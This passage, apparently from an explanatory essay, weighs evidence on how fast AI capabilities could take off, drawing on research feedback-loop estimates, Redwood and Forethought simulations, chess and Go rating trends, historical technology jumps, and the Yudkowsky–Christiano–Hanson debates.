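Even at 60%, the loop would eventually turn a permanent doubling of outside research effort into about two and a half doublings of efficiency instead of one, because each improvement helps researchers find others. The faster progress METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" for improvements, like the one for infections in an epidemic. It adds that the number could rise above 1 before anyone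 notices an acceleration.

Small changes to the inputs can change the conclusion. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the required gain from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if efficiency grew that fast, each doubling probably added fewer index points than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would push the required gain back up. In a METR note on the work (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

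#### What AI companies report

The 9% figure is the weakest part of the calculation because it relies on self-reported productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly four times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Favaro and Clark report that the amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code may not lead to more discoveries. All these figures also measure the total effect of using AI, while the calculation depends on the effect of one more index point.

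The companies have clearly changed how they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who first wrote everything themselves, then got short pieces of code from chatbots, and then used agents that write and edit whole files. A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced in Willison (2026) shows its median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Both accounts come from the companies themselves. Spending is also an input to research, so a steep rise in it lowers r unless discoveries rise just as steeply.

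The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives a more direct view of what agents can discover. The Decoder reports METR's finding that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. At that rate, the whole improvement took around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person, and much of that time went into ideas that failed.

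METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. So far agents have made only small contributions, but the test is hard because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may fill many baskets at first, but it can't finish the tree. A burst of improvements from a new model is therefore weak evidence that the next burst will be as large.

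Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to get better evidence. AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone brought most of the benefit of doubling both, a shortage of experiments would be a weak constraint.

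## Whether steady gains per doubling rule out sudden jumps

Even if every doubling of computing power added the same amount of capability, takeoff could be fast if many doublings happened within a year, or if something other than more computing power caused a sudden jump.

### Twenty doublings in a year

Redwood Research's median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company, assuming people try to go as fast as possible. That is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 days. At the recent rate of growth, which Redwood puts at fifteenfold a year, 20 doublings take about five years.

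The table shows what 20 doublings would add to a chess rating. The middle row uses the curve that fitted Houdini's results, where each doubling adds 12% less than the one before.

| Gain per doubling | Total gain | Equivalent at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 points every time | 1,400 | 28 years |
| 70 points at first, then 12% less each time | 540 | 11 years |
| 14 points every time | 280 | 6 years |

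A gain of 1,400 points would take a club player rated 1500 past Carlsen's record rating. If each doubling added less than 14 points, the smallest gain in hippke's test of Stockfish 8, the total gain for the year would be under 280 points.

Redwood's own forecast also assumes a constant gain of 1.2 standard deviations of human ability per order of magnitude, so six orders of magnitude add 7.2 standard deviations. The systems would start slightly below the best human researchers and end about six standard deviations above them. For comparison, the best person in a profession of two million is five standard deviations above the median. The number of copies would also grow from 20,000 to 20 million, and each would think four times as fast.

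This forecast of a very fast takeoff therefore shares the sceptics' premise about returns. Redwood calls the estimate speculative and warns that returns might diminish steeply just beyond the human range, where comparisons between people no longer help to estimate them.

#### Forethought's simulation

Forethought simulated a similar period in more detail. At the start, AI systems replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable ones that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed, and the time needed for each doubling of software follows from the last:

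next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the returns to research, and p describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. When p is 0.3, twice as many researchers make progress 23% faster. The simulation lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, until r reaches zero at an assumed limit on how good software can get.

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
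| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Effect of extra researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Room for improvement | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 |

Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and within four months in about 40%. In about 20% of runs, at least ten years of progress happened within one year. For comparison, the first version of ChatGPT came out three years after GPT-2.

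Most of this speed comes from the initial speed-up rather than acceleration. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that rate, one year would bring eight years' worth of software progress. Forethought assumes software has produced half of recent AI progress, so this counts as four years of overall progress. With the median values, each early doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

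The result therefore depends heavily on the eightfold speed-up, for which the evidence is thin. Estimates from five AI researchers in a survey imply about a tenfold speed-up on average, and a simple economic model gave fifteenfold. Forethought chose a lower figure to be cautious. It also warns that weaker AI systems might find the easy improvements first, leaving less for later ones. The model sets no ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve with a fixed supply of experiments, which favours faster progress.

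Forethought explicitly assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep adding as much capability as it has in recent years, so a constant gain supports this route to a fast takeoff. A shrinking gain counts against it, because the same number of doublings then achieves less and each doubling improves the AI researchers less than the one before. Forethought doubles its estimate of r because better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. In a separate estimate that counts only efficiency, it puts r at about 1 to 2 and still considers a value above 1 fairly likely. That estimate leaves out several downward adjustments behind the median of 1.2, including the one for fixed hardware.

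### Jumps in the historical record

Forethought's model follows smooth trends, so it can't show how likely a sudden jump is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated by Grace and others in 2020) looks for jumps in the history of technology. It measures each jump by how many years earlier it came than the previous trend predicted. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. At that rate, reaching 800 would have taken 100 years, so a new record of 800 today is 95 years early.

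Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Ten events were clearly more than a century ahead of a trend. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, though they don't seem to have been a clear advance in cost-effectiveness. The counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain them.

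Jumps of a century or more appeared in 11 of the 16 trends for single features of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends for how well a product did its job. This is mild evidence against a large jump in general AI ability, although six trends are very few.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend people expect to continue. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a trend that was already accelerating. If AI progress is speeding up, the same advance will look like a smaller jump.

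#### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the top rating on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. At 50 points a year, such a jump would be about 500 points. The most notable jump, which came with Rybka 3 and new hardware in 2008, equaled only four years of progress.

This is good evidence that ordinary chess programs improved gradually. But the list rates programs on standard hardware, so it wouldn't show a jump from a special machine such as Deep Blue. It also leaves out AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

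AlexNet, which won an image recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks, was not a ten-year jump either. But AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with, a short record for establishing a trend.

### AlphaGo and new methods

A new method can improve results without more computing power, and the best-known example in games is AlphaGo. Its self-taught successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, reached a superhuman level after three days of training. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats this as evidence for rapid takeoff. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Researchers achieved this by improving and simplifying the program's design, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admits he would have lost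 money betting against such rapid progress.

In a later online discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated the size of the jump. He put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five years, so it came 11 years early. Part of the gain came from faster hardware, and self-play probably inflated the ratings. His final estimate was about ten years, twice his first guess, which would just qualify as a jump by AI Impacts' definition.

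Yudkowsky worried that people could look back and choose whichever measure made the progress seem smooth, such as handicap stones instead of Elo points. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

They also disagree about what the jump implies for AI in general. Christiano thinks it happened because few people had worked on Go programs, so a well-funded company could make rapid progress. He expects jumps to become rarer as a technology becomes more important and attracts more investment. Hanson similarly argues that most innovation comes from many small improvements, and that one capable system with a simple design is weak evidence of how complex a general AI would have to be.

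Chess offers some support for Christiano's explanation. Programmers had been competing at chess for decades, and Felten estimates that AlphaZero was only about two years ahead of the trend there. But chess programs were also closer to perfect play, which left less room for a jump, so the comparison can't show which of the two explanations is right.

AlphaGo Zero's training also shows how steep gains from a new method can be. According to Redwood, one version rose from 2,400 to 4,000 points between the 15th and 40th hours. Training compute doubled about 1.4 times over that period, so the version gained more than 1,100 points per doubling, compared with 150 in Hex. Redwood cautions that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same ratings.

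Steady gains per doubling are not evidence for or against a sudden jump from a new method. The tests of MoGo and Pachi measured how much those programs improved with more search, so no one could have used them to predict what a neural network trained by self-play would achieve.

### More hardware and unused hardware

A company could also try to jump ahead by using far more computing power than its rivals. In chess, jumping ten years ahead, a gain of 500 points, would take about seven doublings at 70 points per doubling, or 140 times as much computing power. At 24 points per doubling, Stockfish 8's average at its highest speeds, it would take 21 doublings, or about two million times as much.

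The pattern therefore counts against a sudden jump from a large purchase of computing power, especially where the gain per doubling shrinks. Similarly, if effective compute for language models is already growing fifteenfold a year, a sudden tenfold increase brings only about ten months of progress at the usual rate. But a company could instead use the new hardware to run more AI researchers, and the chess tests don't measure the benefit of that.

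A hardware overhang could produce a jump without anyone buying more hardware. At its widest, the overhang in chess equaled slightly more than ten years of progress, so a programmer who had somehow written Stockfish 8 in 1994 could have caused a ten-year jump. But programmers found the improvements gradually, and the Swedish list shows no jump of that size.

An overhang of spare hardware therefore limits how large a jump could be but doesn't show that one will happen. Steady gains per doubling aren't evidence against a sudden jump, because a jump's suddenness depends on how abruptly someone finds a better program. They do limit how much the spare hardware adds once that program exists.

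### Thresholds

Small, steady gains can also have a large effect when a system crosses a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in steps. After each earlier step the neutron level rose and levelled off, but after the last it kept climbing until the operators shut the reactor down.

If each neutron leads to an average of k new ones, a steady supply of outside neutrons produces a total proportional to

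1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. The same formula describes the feedback in AI research, with k as the strength of the loop.

| Strength of the loop, k | Total effect of one unit of outside effort |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | grows without limit |

The top row corresponds to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 60%. Even if each advance in AI strengthened the loop by the same 0.1, each would have a larger effect than the one before. Growth just above the threshold could still be slow, as it was in Fermi's reactor.

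Christiano thinks the warning period would be long. He expects the time an AI system would need to improve itself to a far superhuman level without human help to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, going from two years to two hours would take 13 years, so a system that needed two years would appear long before one that needed two hours. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system would come first but doubts that the gap would have to be longer than two years. He expects a critical range in which systems go from being unable to sustain their own improvement to improving very quickly.

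Competition creates another kind of threshold. Three doublings at 70 points each take a program from 100 points behind its opponent to 110 points ahead, which raises its expected score from 36% to 65%. In a match of 100 games without draws, it would go from almost certainly losing to almost certainly winning. At 14 points per doubling, the same change would take 15 doublings.

A constant gain per doubling isn't evidence against thresholds, and it ensures that a program will eventually reach any threshold on its scale if the doublings continue. If the gain shrinks, the program will take longer to reach the threshold and may never do so. In both cases, steady progress gives people some warning only if they know where the threshold is.

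### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially growing effort. Going from *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, to *Homo erectus* took roughly two million years, and going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about the same time, rather than ten times as long. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. One problem is that elapsed time is a poor measure of evolutionary effort, because the strength of selection can change.

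Brain size gives a more direct comparison with computing power. A human brain is three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, which is at most two doublings. At 70 Elo points each, two doublings would multiply the odds of winning a contest by only about 2.2. This seems far too little to explain why humans built cities and spacecraft and chimpanzees did not.

Differences among people suggest larger returns to brain size, but perhaps still not large enough to explain the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Redwood starts from the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. At that rate, a tenfold difference in size would add six standard deviations, and the difference between chimpanzee and human brains would add three to four, or around 50 IQ points. People who score 50 points below average can usually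 still learn language, so size alone probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The calculation is rough because brain size may be correlated with other causes of high scores, such as good health.

Yudkowsky thinks evolution found better algorithms, which then made larger brains more worthwhile. He argues that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become highly intelligent first, because a bigger brain would have used a smaller share of their energy. Christiano thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans comes from brain size, or from more of the changes already under way in primates. He points out that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever animals.

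Christiano also doubts that evolution is a good model for AI development. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at those things. But AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find such changes earlier and get the benefits more gradually. This is a strong objection to predicting a jump from human evolution alone, though developers can overlook a simple improvement for years.

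Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the causes of takeoff in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson attributed the advantage of human brains over chimpanzee brains to culture, a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge across generations. A small change in the brain could then have had enormous effects over thousands of years without making any individual much more intelligent. This would be a threshold effect, which is compatible with modest returns to brain size.

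Yudkowsky replies that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. He argues that this should not have happened if accumulated knowledge were a strong barrier to rapid progress. But the rules of Go are fully known, so a program can generate all the experience it needs by playing, whereas much knowledge in medicine or engineering comes from slow experiments. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difference but doubts that learning such facts would hold up an AI for long.

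If a better algorithm or the start of cumulative culture caused the jump in human evolution, steady gains in chess don't count against a similar jump in AI. If larger brains alone caused it, the human case would be evidence that returns to computing power can be much higher outside chess. Hanson's explanation, cumulative culture, gives the least reason to expect another such jump, because language models already learn from the knowledge people have accumulated in writing.
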